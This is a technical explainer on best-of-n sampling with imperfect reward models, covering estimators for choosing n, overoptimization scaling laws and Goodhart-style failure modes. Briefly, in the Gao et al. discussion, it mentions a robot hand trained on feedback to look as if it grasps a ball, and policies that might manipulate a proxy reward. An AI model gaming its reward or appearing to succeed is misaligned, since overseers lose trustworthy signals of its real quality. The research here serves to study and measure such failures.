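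The starting point is a general method for evaluating one policy with data from another. As *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) describes it, a reward predictor supplies a baseline, and observed rewards correct it where they exist. The result is unbiased if either the predictor or the estimated action probabilities are accurate, hence "doubly robust". For best-of-n the steps are:

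1. For each prompt, take the one labelled answer and draw N − 1 unlabelled answers from the reference policy. Give all N a proxy score.
2. Predict the true score of each answer. The predictor can be a simple curve fitted on other prompts that converts proxy scores into the probability of being correct.
3. Apply the subset estimator to the predictions. This gives the baseline.
4. Subtract the predicted score of the labelled answer from its true score, and multiply the difference by that answer's density ratio between best-of-n and the reference policy. If L of the other N − 1 answers score lower and there are no ties, the estimated ratio is n × C(L, n − 1) / C(N − 1, n − 1).
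5. Add this correction to the baseline and average over prompts.

Suppose the predictor assigns the five Mont Blanc answers 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, in order of rank. For n = 3 the baseline is 0.75, well above the subset estimate of 0.52, because the predicted score for the top answer is too high. The density ratios are 0, 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 3. If the labelled answer is the one at rank 5, the correction is 3 × (0.3 − 0.8) = −1.5 and the estimate is −0.75, which is impossible for a score between 0 and 1. The estimates for the five possible choices of labelled answer are 0.75, 0.75, 0.80, 1.05 and −0.75, which average exactly 0.52. The correction removes the predictor's bias on average, but the estimate for a single prompt can be far off, so the method needs many prompts.

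On GSM8K, Schweisthal and colleagues revealed the correctness of one random answer for each of 3,973 problems and repeated this 500 times. They compared the full estimator with the baseline alone and with a version that uses only the density ratios and labels. All figures are for n = 256 and cover the six model-scorer pairs.

| Estimator | Width of 95% interval (percentage points) | Share of intervals containing the true value |
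|---|---|---|
| Baseline alone | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0% |
| Density ratios alone | 62.5 to 73.7 | 92 to 95% |
| Doubly robust | 13.4 to 36.4 | 75 to 90% |

By n = 4, the baseline's intervals had already stopped containing the true value. At n = 256, its typical error was still smaller than the doubly robust estimator's in all six pairings, because a constant bias of a few points can add less to the typical error than large random errors do. The doubly robust intervals were narrower than those from density ratios alone, but still much too wide to detect Qwen's loss of 1.5 points. They also contained the true value less often than they should at n = 256.

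The cause is a shortage of relevant labels, since at large n only labelled answers near the top of their pool have a density ratio much above zero. The 3,973 labels were equivalent to about 25 equally weighted ones at n = 256 and about 10 at n = 512. One label per prompt can therefore be enough to choose among small and moderate n, but for n in the hundreds the operator needs either far more prompts or labels on high-ranking answers.

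### Choosing n from the estimates

Schweisthal and colleagues tested two rules for choosing n from 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256. Value Maximization picks the n with the highest estimated quality. Safe Improvement computes a lower confidence bound on each n's improvement over n = 1 and picks the n with the highest bound, or n = 1 if no bound is positive. The bounds are simultaneous, so all of them hold at once with 95% confidence. Separate bounds would be too optimistic, because a search over nine values tends to pick one that did well in the sample by chance.

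For Qwen with OASST, where n = 1 was best, Value Maximization with the doubly robust estimator chose a harmful n in 73% of 100 repetitions and lost 0.82 points on average. Safe Improvement reduced these figures to 14% and 0.19 points. When the scorer is good, however, caution reduces the gain. For Gemma with Skywork, Safe Improvement gained 20.57 points, compared with 22.91 for Value Maximization and 23.71 for always using n = 256.

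In theory, the rate of harmful choices is at most about 5% in large samples. The 14% rate shows that this limit did not hold at this sample size, probably because the intervals were narrow at large n. Extending the grid to 512 raised the rate to 33%. Safe Improvement with density ratios alone chose a harmful n in only 1% of repetitions, but because its intervals were wide, it gained only 0.38 of a possible 3.11 points for Qwen with Skywork.

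These results suggest the following procedure.

1. Collect prompts like those the system will receive, leaving out any that the reward model saw in training. Split them by prompt into a part for fitting a predictor (if the method needs one), a part for choosing n, and a part for the final check. Schweisthal and colleagues used 3,500, 3,973 and 1,319 problems.
2. Set the largest n that the budget allows and draw a pool several times that size for each prompt.
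3. Label the answers by the standard that matters in use. If a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, the true score must include that cost. Where labels are cheap, label the whole pool and use the subset estimator. Where only one answer per prompt has a label, use the doubly robust estimator and restrict the range of n.
4. For each prompt and each n, compute the estimated improvement over n = 1. Average over prompts, and find simultaneous intervals by resampling whole prompts, since answers to the same prompt are not independent evidence.
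5. Choose n by its lower bound, or keep n = 1 if no bound is positive. If several values are indistinguishable, take the smallest, which costs least.
6. Measure the chosen n once on the part set aside for the final check. Repeat the procedure after any change to the reference policy, the scorer or the kind of prompt.

Gui, Shao and colleagues choose a cap on n using half of the prompts, test it on the other half, and then swap the halves. When there are few prompts, this is an alternative to a fixed split between prompts for choosing the cap and prompts for testing it.

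When choosing n, the interval around a decline in accuracy matters more than where accuracy peaks. In one test, a reward model scored 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems without seeing the questions. Accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was 6.0 points lower at n = 256, with a 95% interval of 3.2 to 8.8 points, so the decline was real. When the input kept its usual format but the question was masked, accuracy peaked at n = 96 and declined by 0.8 points, with an interval of −0.7 to 2.3. Because that interval includes zero, the only good reason to prefer 96 to 256 is that it requires fewer samples.

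Measuring small improvements takes many prompts. If the improvement at some n varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.3, 1,000 prompts give a 95% interval of about ±1.9 points for that n alone, and narrowing it to ±0.75 points takes about 6,100 prompts.

Even when quality is still rising with n, running a larger model may be a better use of the same compute. Nakano and colleagues compared the two options and found that some best-of-n sampling was generally efficient, but not too much. Their efficient combinations were best-of-4 for a model with 760 million parameters, best-of-16 for 13 billion and best-of-64 for 175 billion.

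## How true reward changes as n grows

Measuring true quality at each n shows only how one scorer behaves with one reference policy. To learn whether a larger reward model, or more comparisons to train it, would raise the peak or move it to a larger n, researchers have to vary the reward model systematically. Gao and colleagues started this line of work in 2022 and found that gold reward follows a simple curve when plotted against KL divergence. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) added a law for how the height of the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Both studies use a gold reward model in place of people.

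### The gold-reward experiment

Gao and colleagues took their prompts from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to make GPT-3 follow written instructions. The gold model came from the same project and had 6 billion parameters, while the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is usually much larger than the proxies to imitate how real reward models can't fully capture the complexity of human preferences.

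A reference policy with 1.2 billion parameters generated pairs of answers, and the answer with the higher gold reward in each pair was always labeled as preferred. Of the 100,000 comparisons, 10,000 were held out for testing, and each proxy was trained on some or all of the rest. The proxy then ranked new answers, and the subset estimator gave the average gold reward at each n.

Gao and colleagues then rescaled the gold reward to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. A gold reward of 0.5 is therefore half a standard deviation above the reference policy's average.

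On a single prompt, the gold reward can fluctuate as n grows. The table shows the answers that a 12-million-parameter proxy selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| n | Selected answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
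| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Averaged over many prompts, the gold reward follows a smooth curve that first rises and later falls.

### The curve and its peak

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. For small changes to a policy the KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so d behaves more like a distance. Gao and colleagues found that under best-of-n the gold reward fits

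R(d) = d(a − b·d),

where a and b are positive numbers that depend on the proxy. Written out, the gain is a·√KL − b·KL. The first term dominates near the reference policy and the second far from it. For reinforcement learning the same study fitted a different curve, in which the logarithm of d replaces d inside the brackets.

The best-of-n curve has slope a − 2b·d, so it peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). (A caption in the paper's appendix mislabels a/(2b), the distance at the peak, as the maximum score.) The gain returns to zero at d = a/b, where the distance is twice its value at the peak and the KL divergence is four times its value there.

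If a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, values chosen here for easy arithmetic, the gain in true reward peaks at d = 2, where the KL divergence is 4 nats. Solving log n − (n − 1)/n = 4 gives n of about 147. The gain returns to zero at d = 4, or 16 nats, which would take about 24 million draws.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.72 |
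| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.79 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

The curve is flat near its peak. In the example, best-of-16 gets 90% of the maximum gain with about a ninth of the draws needed to reach the peak. In general, stopping at a distance d instead of the best distance d* loses a share (1 − d/d*)² of the maximum gain. A quarter of the KL divergence at the peak corresponds to half of d*, so it gives three quarters of the maximum gain, which takes about six draws in the example.

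The same flatness makes the best n hard to determine, but it also means that missing it slightly does little harm. If b were 0.22 instead of 0.20, the peak would move from n = 147 to 73, and if b were 0.18, it would move to about 378. Keeping n at 147 would lose less than 0.01 standard deviations in either case. The loss is larger far beyond the peak. At n = 60,000, the gain in the example is a third below its maximum and about the same as for best-of-4.

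Gao and colleagues chose this form by trying several and keeping what fitted, not by deriving it, so its success on new data matters. They settled on it when they had results only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The curve fitted to the smaller range predicted the new results well, though the prompts and gold model were the same. With coefficients like those in the example, the return to zero gain is an extrapolation far outside the tested range.

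The proxy reward was harder to model. It looks almost linear in d, but it bends slightly, and a straight line fitted badly. Fitted curves also predicted proxy rewards that were too low at large KL divergences. So there is no comparably reliable formula for the gap between proxy and gold reward at a given n.

### Larger proxies, more data, larger policies

With data fixed at 90,000 comparisons, a and b changed smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. The coefficient b fell as proxies grew, which by itself raises the peak and moves it to a larger n. Because the trends are smooth, Gao and colleagues could predict a proxy's peak gold reward from its size. Two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters barely beat chance at ranking answers and did not follow the trend, so the study left them out.

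More comparisons also led to higher gold rewards and less overoptimization, but the coefficients followed no clean pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size learned almost nothing. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave an average loss of 0.686, barely better than the 0.693 from guessing. Four passes over the same comparisons lowered the loss only to 0.684 and did not change the gold reward after selection, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered the loss to 0.655.

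An operator who can't measure gold reward may still be able to measure a reward model's loss on held-out comparisons. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with equal loss would be equally robust to best-of-n selection, regardless of model size or amount of training data. They plotted loss against gold reward at n = 1,000 and found what they call weak evidence for this.

They also compared the 1.2-billion-parameter reference policy with a 6-billion-parameter one, using the same proxy for both. The larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less from selection, but both curves peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same for both. If that held in general, an operator could keep the same n after moving to a larger policy. Two policies from one family are weak evidence for this, and the GSM8K results of Schweisthal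 and colleagues are evidence against it, since the best n for the same OASST reward model differed between policies.

### How the number of comparisons limits the gain

Aouad and colleagues revisited the question that the 2022 data left unsettled. Their gold model was Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, with 70 billion parameters. The proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and the reference policy was Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They took 1,000 prompts that users had submitted to LMArena, a site for comparing chatbots, and made 300 comparisons for each. They varied the number of comparisons, m, from 600 to 300,000.

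For each trained proxy, the researchers measured the gold reward on 128 other prompts, with 8,192 answers per prompt, at values of n up to 8,192. They recorded the highest average gain at any n. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, this peak gain fitted a constant plus a multiple of √(log m) with an R² of 0.992, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Growth in proportion to √m (0.803) or to m (0.571) fitted much worse.

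More data therefore keeps helping, but only slightly. As the number of comparisons m grows from 600 to 300,000, √(log m) rises only from 2.53 to 3.55. There is no sign of a threshold near 2,000 comparisons like the one in the older experiment. Better pretrained proxies are a likely reason.

Aouad and colleagues explain the law with a theorem about a simplified problem. There is a large stock of possible answers, and their gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability p. The training data contain m comparisons between answers, chosen without knowing their rewards. A policy that has seen the comparisons picks a suitable answer and stays, on average, within K nats of a reference policy that knows nothing about rewards. Its expected gain then satisfies

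gain ≤ σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pm)}).

Each of the two limits has a short explanation.

- **The KL limit.** This is the gain of the tilted policy, σ√(2K), which no policy can exceed at that divergence even if it knows every reward exactly.
- **The data limit.** The m comparisons involve at most 2m different answers. An answer that never appeared in a comparison has an average expected reward, because nothing is known about it. The policy can therefore do no better than to find the best of the compared answers that suit the prompt, about 2pm of them. The expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most σ√(2·log(1 + 2pm)).

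The theorem also gives a method that comes close to this ceiling. The method takes about √(2m) answers and ranks them by comparing every pair once. For each prompt, it draws a random batch of about e^K suitable answers from this set and returns the highest-ranked one. This is best-of-n with the ranking as the scorer. When both K and p√(2m) are large, its gain approaches σ·√(2·min{K, log(p√(2m))}). This formula has √m where the ceiling has m, which lowers the gain by a factor of at most about √2. The gain grows at the same rate with noisy labels, as long as the noise follows the Bradley-Terry model.

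### What the law says about n

The theorem suggests letting the KL divergence K grow with log m, where m is the number of comparisons. Setting K below the limit set by the data gives up achievable gains, while setting it higher adds selection that the comparisons cannot inform. Since best-of-n moves the distribution by about log n − 1 nats, doubling the number of comparisons justifies at most doubling n according to the ceiling, and multiplying it by 1.4 according to the construction.

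The theorem doesn't determine the value of n. With m = 300,000 and p = 1, setting the KL divergence equal to the data limit in the ceiling gives n of about 1.6 million, while setting it equal to the limit from the construction gives about 2,100. With p = 0.01, the two values are about 16,000 and 20. Aouad and colleagues describe p as a stylized measure of how well comparisons carry over between prompts, and an operator can't measure it directly.

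The rule agrees with the 2022 curve if more data lowers b and leaves a unchanged. The curve's peak gain, a²/(4b), equals a/2 times the distance d at the peak, so with a fixed, a peak gain that grows like √(log m) means that d at the peak does too. The KL divergence at the peak would then grow like log m, and the best n like a power of m. Whether a stays constant is uncertain, since Gao and colleagues found no clean pattern for either coefficient as the data grew.

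### How well the experiments support the law

The experiments clearly rule out growth in proportion to m or √m, but they distinguish √(log m) from log m much less clearly. The table gives R² for the settings where both values are available.

| Proxy | Labels | Method | √(log m) | log m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Exact | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 |
| 0.6B | Exact | Tilted policy | 0.991 | 0.988 |
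| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Tilted policy | 0.947 | 0.949 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Tilted policy | 0.953 | 0.948 |
| 4B | Exact | Tilted policy | 0.970 | 0.963 |

For the smallest proxy, no difference between the two forms is statistically significant, and log m fits slightly better with noisy labels. For the two larger proxies with exact labels, Aouad and colleagues report that √(log m) fits significantly better. The 97 to 99% fit given in the paper's abstract applies only to exact labels. With noisy labels, about a third of which differ from the exact ones, the fit is between 94.7 and 96.3%.

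The √(log m) and log m forms are hard to tell apart because they nearly coincide over this range and each fit uses only ten trained models. Curves that agree at m = 600 and m = 300,000 differ in between by at most 4% of the total rise. They would separate slowly with more data. A further hundredfold increase, to 30 million comparisons, would add 59% of the rise observed so far under √(log m) and 74% under log m. The choice between the two forms hardly matters when deciding whether to buy ten times as many comparisons.

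The measurement of the peak has weaknesses. At n = 8,192 the whole pool forms a single batch, so the estimate depends on one selected answer for each of 128 prompts. Taking the highest of several noisy averages also tends to overestimate the peak. If a curve is still rising at n = 8,192, the recorded peak is lower than the true one. The experiment increased m only by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covers just two prompts. The experiment did not test the effect of collecting more comparisons on the same prompts.

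The theorem matches the experiment less closely than the fits suggest. In the theorem, comparisons help only with answers that appeared in them, but every test answer in the experiment was new and belonged to a new prompt. All of the measured gain therefore came from generalization, which the theorem represents only through p. The upper bound also doesn't by itself explain why the peak keeps growing. At n = 8,192 the KL divergence is 8.0 nats, and with p = 1 the data limit passes that value at about 1,500 comparisons. Beyond that point, the bound depends only on the KL divergence. The observed growth up to 300,000 comparisons fits the theory only if the comparisons give information about far fewer answers than the bound allows. The gold rewards were not normally distributed either. On each of four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the distribution had a longer tail of bad answers.

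The theorem also doesn't predict that true reward falls. Its proxy is each answer's expected gold reward given the comparisons, which is the best possible use of the data. Selecting harder on such a proxy can't lower the expected gold reward, so the gain levels off once the data are exhausted. Aouad and colleagues warn that letting KL divergence grow faster than log m risks overoptimization, but this warning comes from the earlier experiments and from general experience with reward models. A fall requires a reward model that is confidently wrong about some answers, and the theorem's assumptions exclude such models. An operator can therefore use the theorem to tell when more samples stop helping, but not how much damage they do afterwards.

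### What a gold model leaves out

The riddle about holes and water shows a limit of the method. The gold model scored the pothole answer 0.55 and the correct answer, the sponge, 0.48. Best-of-30,000 therefore counts as better than best-of-10 on this prompt, though most people would disagree.

The experiment leaves out the difference between the gold model's labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues mention labellers who choose an option that only appears to match their intent. For example, a simulated robot hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. In a forum summary of the study, leogao, its first author, wrote that this omitted difference plausibly accounts for most of the difficulty of specifying an objective that matches human intent. True quality could therefore peak at a smaller n than the gold reward does.

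A second concern in the study is that reward models may resemble one another. Its gold model and proxies all came from the GPT-3 family, so the proxies may have learned the gold model's preferences more easily than they would have learned people's. Aouad and colleagues reduced this problem by using a Llama model for the gold reward and Qwen models for the proxies, but they still list a test with human preferences as future work.

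### Curves judged by people, and newer models

Stiennon and colleagues compared ROUGE with reward models, using human judges, at values of n up to 2,048, or 6.6 nats. Quality under ROUGE selection peaked early, then seemed to fall much faster than under selection by the reward models. In the same project, reinforcement learning against an earlier reward model improved summaries at first, then made them clearly worse in the eyes of human labellers, until the reward model's predictions ran opposite to the labellers' choices. One of the trained models was 250 nats from its starting point, a distance that best-of-n could never reach in practice. These results show that overoptimization also occurs when people, rather than gold models, judge quality, but they don't test the formula d(a − b·d) against human judgements.

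OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that best-of-4 alone gave WebGPT a significant gain in human preference. This is consistent with true reward rising fastest at small n. Human preferences can themselves fail to measure what matters, according to the post.

The closest test of the formula with human ratings covers only its beginning. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, studied collections of summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated. They shifted weight gradually towards items with high proxy scores, as the tilted policy does, and tracked the average human rating. For small shifts they proved that the gain is A·d + B·d², which has the same form as the 2022 curve when B is negative. The first coefficient is

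A = √2 × (correlation between proxy and human ratings) × (standard deviation of the human ratings).

The worked example's initial slope of 0.8 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.57 if ratings have a standard deviation of 1. The second coefficient depends on how good the items with extreme proxy scores are, which cannot be determined from the correlation alone.

Choi and colleagues estimated both coefficients from 30% of the items and predicted the gain on the rest. At 0.10 nats on the summaries, the average error was 8% of the gain, compared with 14% when they used A alone. This is good evidence that the two-term form fits human ratings, but only very close to the reference policy. Even best-of-2 moves the distribution by up to 0.19 nats, and of the 2,101 best-of-n results they computed, only 4 lay within the range they had checked. They also warn that a negative B shows only that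 the gain is beginning to level off, not that it will later fall, let alone at which n.

Curves exist for newer language models, for example on GSM8K, but nobody appears to have fitted the 2022 formula to these curves and tested its predictions at larger n. Aouad and colleagues fitted only the height of the peak.

In image generation, the effect of increasing n depended on the type of prompt. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* used a vision-language model to select images and measured accuracy by whether they matched the prompt. Averaged over 398 prompts, accuracy was still rising at n = 32. On the hard prompts, it rose until about n = 120 and then stayed flat. But on prompts that asked for new objects, it peaked at n = 20 and was 0.6 percentage points lower at n = 32. Average accuracy can therefore still be rising when n is already too large for one type of prompt.

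## Why reward model errors matter more at large n

In the gold-reward experiments, true reward rises with n and then falls. Whether it falls depends on which answers the reward model's errors affect and how large the biggest errors are. With some imperfect reward models, true reward keeps rising however large n gets.

### Independent normal noise

In the mildest case, the proxy reward is the true reward plus noise, the noise is independent of the true reward, and both follow normal distributions. Gao and colleagues prove that an answer with proxy reward s then has an expected true reward of

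mean true reward + (s − mean proxy reward) × Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise)).

This is a rising straight line in s. Best-of-n raises the winner's proxy reward, so it also raises the true reward by a fixed fraction of that increase. The same formula holds approximately if the noise is not normal but stays within a small range.

If true reward and noise both have variance 1, the fraction is one half. At n = 4 the proxy reward rises by 1.46 and the true reward by 0.73. At n = 1,000 the rises are 4.58 and 2.29. The proxy reward overstates the selected answer's quality more as n grows, but the true reward also keeps rising, so the only downside of drawing more answers is the extra compute. This is true even though the reward model misorders a quarter of all pairs of answers.

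Gao and colleagues conclude that this kind of noise cannot explain the decline in their curves. Either the noise had a different distribution or something else caused the decline.

### Rare answers with top scores

A reward model might rank ordinary answers perfectly but give its highest scores to answers that contain an invented citation. If one answer in a thousand contains one, best-of-n returns such an answer whenever at least one appears among the n samples, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

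Suppose ordinary answers have normally distributed true rewards with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and answers with an invented citation have a true reward of 0.

| n | Chance of returning a flawed answer | Average true reward | Average without the blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.52 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.27 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.19 | 3.24 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 0.02 | 3.68 |

True reward peaks at about 2.28 near n = 130. By n = 5,000, selection has lost almost all of its benefit.

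An ordinary accuracy test would barely reveal the problem. In 10,000 held-out comparisons, about 20 would include a flawed answer, and the reward model would get about 10 of those wrong, for an accuracy of 99.9%. The reward model with normal noise would be only 75% accurate, yet it never causes a decline. Accuracy on typical pairs is therefore a poor predictor of what happens at large n. A test has to include answers from the very top of the score range, and the simplest way to get them is to take the winners of large batches and label them.

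Where the errors rank by score matters as much as how many there are. If the same flawed answers scored higher than only 99% of draws, the chance that best-of-n returned one would peak at 3.7%, at n of about 100. At n = 1,000 the chance would be 0.004%, because better answers would almost always outscore them. In the same way, best-of-n stopped selecting the tornado answer to the riddle about holes and water at larger n.

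### Errors with heavy tails

Errors that are independent of quality can also cancel the gain if very large errors are common enough. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−cx) with c > 0. Distributions whose density falls as a power of x, such as 1/x⁴, have heavy tails, while the normal distribution has a light tail.

Suppose true quality is normal with standard deviation 1, and an answer has a proxy reward of 10. If the error is also normal with standard deviation 1, a quality of 5 with an error of 5 is about 72 billion times as likely as a quality of 0 with an error of 10. If the error's density instead falls as 1/x⁴, a quality of 0 with an error of 10 is about 17,000 times as likely as a quality of 5 with an error of 5.

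Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, turn this into a theorem about selection by a threshold. It assumes that:

- quality and error are independent, and quality has a finite mean;
- the error is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than a heavy tail, under which a large sum of two errors almost always comes from one extreme error;
- the tail of quality is lighter than the tail of the error by more than a factor of tᵖ, for some p > 1, at large values t.

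As the threshold rises, the average true quality of the answers that pass then returns to that of unselected answers. It does not fall below that average, so the harm is limited to the lost gain and wasted samples. Conversely, Kwa and colleagues also prove that if quality has no upper limit and the error is independent of quality with a sufficiently light tail, such as a normal one, average true quality grows without limit.

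Both results carry over to best-of-n, although it does not use a fixed threshold. Given the runner-up's score, the winner has the same distribution as a single draw that beats that score. Best-of-n therefore acts like a threshold set at the runner-up's score, which rises as n grows.

The table compares normal errors with errors that follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose density falls as 1/x⁴. Both have variance 3. True quality is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the average true quality of the answers that pass is the density of the proxy reward at the threshold divided by the share of answers above it.

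| Share of answers that pass | Average true quality, heavy-tailed error | Average true quality, normal error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 9 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 1 in 22 | 0.91 | 1.05 |
| 1 in 52 | 0.77 | 1.22 |
| 1 in 450 | 0.38 | 1.57 |
| 1 in 3,700 | 0.19 | 1.86 |

At small n, the heavy-tailed error does slightly less harm than the normally distributed one. An experiment that tests only small n could therefore make the reward model that does more harm at large n look better.

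Whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors is an open question. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 answers from Llama 7B-chat looked approximately normal. The team also searched directly for high-scoring token sequences. The highest-scoring one they found had a probability of about e^(−1,340) under the language model, so sampling would never produce it. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but do not prove them. A sample of 16,000 also gives little information about answers much rarer than one in several thousand, which are the ones that matter when n is in the tens of thousands.

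### Errors that depend on quality

If the errors were light-tailed and independent of quality, the converse theorem would rule out the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and quality are not independent. They also say that a better search might find heavy tails in the open models, or that OpenAI's reward models may have had them.

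In Kwa and colleagues' example of dependence, quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Answers with quality between −1 and 1 receive a normal error with variance 4, and all other answers receive no error. The error averages zero at every level of quality and has a light tail, yet the gain no longer grows without limit. A very high proxy reward almost always comes from a mediocre answer with a large error, since an answer with no error would need true quality equal to its score. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of average true quality as 0, which appears to be a slip. The limit is 1, because the better answers between −1 and 1 need a smaller error to reach the same score.

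A small change to the example makes strict selection harmful. Suppose the reward model is noisy only about bad answers, those with quality between −2 and −1. Among the 1 in 34 answers that score highest, average true quality is 1.57. Among the top 1 in 300 it is 0.53, and among the top 1 in 1,800 it is −0.97, far worse than with no selection. The crossover formula of Yano and colleagues assumes the same pattern. This is plausible because a reward model is trained on many competent answers, but there are more ways for an answer to be bad, and some bad answers may look like nothing in the training data.

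### The Goodhart taxonomy and answer length

Gao and colleagues discuss their results using a taxonomy by Manheim and Garrabrant, who distinguish regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial forms of Goodhart's law.

Regressional Goodhart means selecting partly for noise, as happens with independent normal errors. Because the proxy reward rises roughly in proportion to the distance d from the reference policy, Gao and colleagues can compare its slope with the coefficient a of their gold-reward curve. They interpret the difference as the gain lost to noise.

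Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model could learn to prefer length. That preference would work among ordinary answers. At large n, however, the selected answers would be longer than almost anything in the training data, and at some point extra length would stop improving an answer while still raising its score. In other experiments with the same prompts, they saw optimized models produce very long answers where people would have preferred a short one.

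Causal Goodhart can involve length too. Informative answers tend to be both better and longer, so length correlates with quality without causing it. Selecting for length gives longer answers that need not contain more information. Gao and colleagues would expect this to look like regressional Goodhart in their curves. The reward model scores longer answers higher in both the extremal and causal cases, but the extremal failure appears only once the selected answers leave the familiar range, while the causal failure can waste some of the selection even at small n.

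Adversarial Goodhart requires a policy that actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought the models of 2022 could not do this, and they warned that their scaling laws may break down for models that can.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes most of the decline in gold reward, and so most of the coefficient b, to extremal Goodhart. This would explain why b shrinks as reward models grow, since larger ones are more robust on unfamiliar answers. The attribution is reasonable, but the experiment did not separate extremal Goodhart from other causes. Regressional Goodhart can also produce a decline when the noise is independent and heavy-tailed.

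### Mean squared error and expected reward

Theorists have tried to bound the damage from reward model errors using only the model's average error on ordinary answers. They measure this damage as regret, which is how far a method falls short of a chosen comparison policy.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) measures reward model error by ε², the mean squared difference between proxy and true reward over answers from the reference policy. This mean can be small even when the error on a rare answer is large, because an error of size Δ on an answer with probability q adds only qΔ² to the mean. A mean of ε² therefore allows an error as large as ε/√q on that answer.

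If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.05, an answer that appears in 3% of draws can be scored too high by up to 0.29, and 95% of best-of-100 batches contain it. An answer that appears in 0.3% of draws can be scored too high by up to 0.91, and 95% of best-of-1,000 batches contain it. As n grows, batches are therefore more likely to include rare answers, whose scores can be further off, and the possible loss grows as ε√n. In a case that Huang and colleagues construct, the regret of best-of-n is at least 0.17·ε·√n.

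*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* uses a family of error measures that shows how much averaging understates large errors. For a given β, the measure is (1/β) times the logarithm of the average of e^(β × squared error). It approaches the mean squared error as β approaches 0, and the largest squared error on any answer as β grows. If one answer in a thousand has an error of 1 and the rest have none, the measure is 0.001 near β = 0, 0.31 at β = 10 and close to 1 for very large β. A bound based on the largest error would hold for every n, but nobody can estimate that error from a sample of ordinary answers.

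Huang and colleagues conclude that best-of-n is in general suboptimal for expected reward, and that a regularized variant can do better. But according to Sriraman and Block, a well-tuned best-of-n mostly beat the variant in the experiments, either by giving better answers or by needing fewer samples.

### Pairwise error and win rate

Sriraman and Block, whose second author also worked on the 2025 analysis, bound the regret in true win rate against the reference policy. Let e be their pairwise error, the share of ordinary pairs that the reward model misorders, with a tie on one side only counting as half an error. Up to a constant factor, the regret of best-of-n is then at most

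n·e·log(1/e) + E_M, with M = n/log(1/e).

The first term covers damage from misranked answers. Best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely, so the winner's average disagreement with the true ranking is at most n times that of an ordinary answer. In the invented citations example, the pairwise error is about 0.001, so at n = 100 the proxy win rate can overstate the true one by at most 0.1. The actual overstatement is fairly close to this limit, at about 0.05, because a flawed answer wins 9.5% of the time and truly beats only half of ordinary answers, though the reward model ranks it above nearly all of them.

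E_M is the part of the comparison policy's probability that exceeds M times the reference policy's. It represents good answers that best-of-n has not yet found. Suppose the comparison policy always gives an excellent answer of a kind that the reference policy produces once in 500 draws. Then E_M is 1 − M/500 for M up to 500, and zero beyond.

The logarithm appears because finding such an answer reliably takes more than 500 draws. A batch of 500 draws contains none 37% of the time. The chance of a miss is roughly exp(−n/M), so n has to be about M log(1/e), where e is the pairwise error, to make a miss as rare as a misordered pair.

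As n grows, the first term rises and E_M falls, so an intermediate n is best. Suppose e is 0.001 and the comparison policy picks at random from the truly best 5% of answers, which gives it a chi-squared divergence of 19 from the reference policy. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the best n is then about √(19/0.001), or 138, and the regret is on the order of 0.14. In this form of the bound, cutting e to a quarter of its value doubles the best n and halves the regret.

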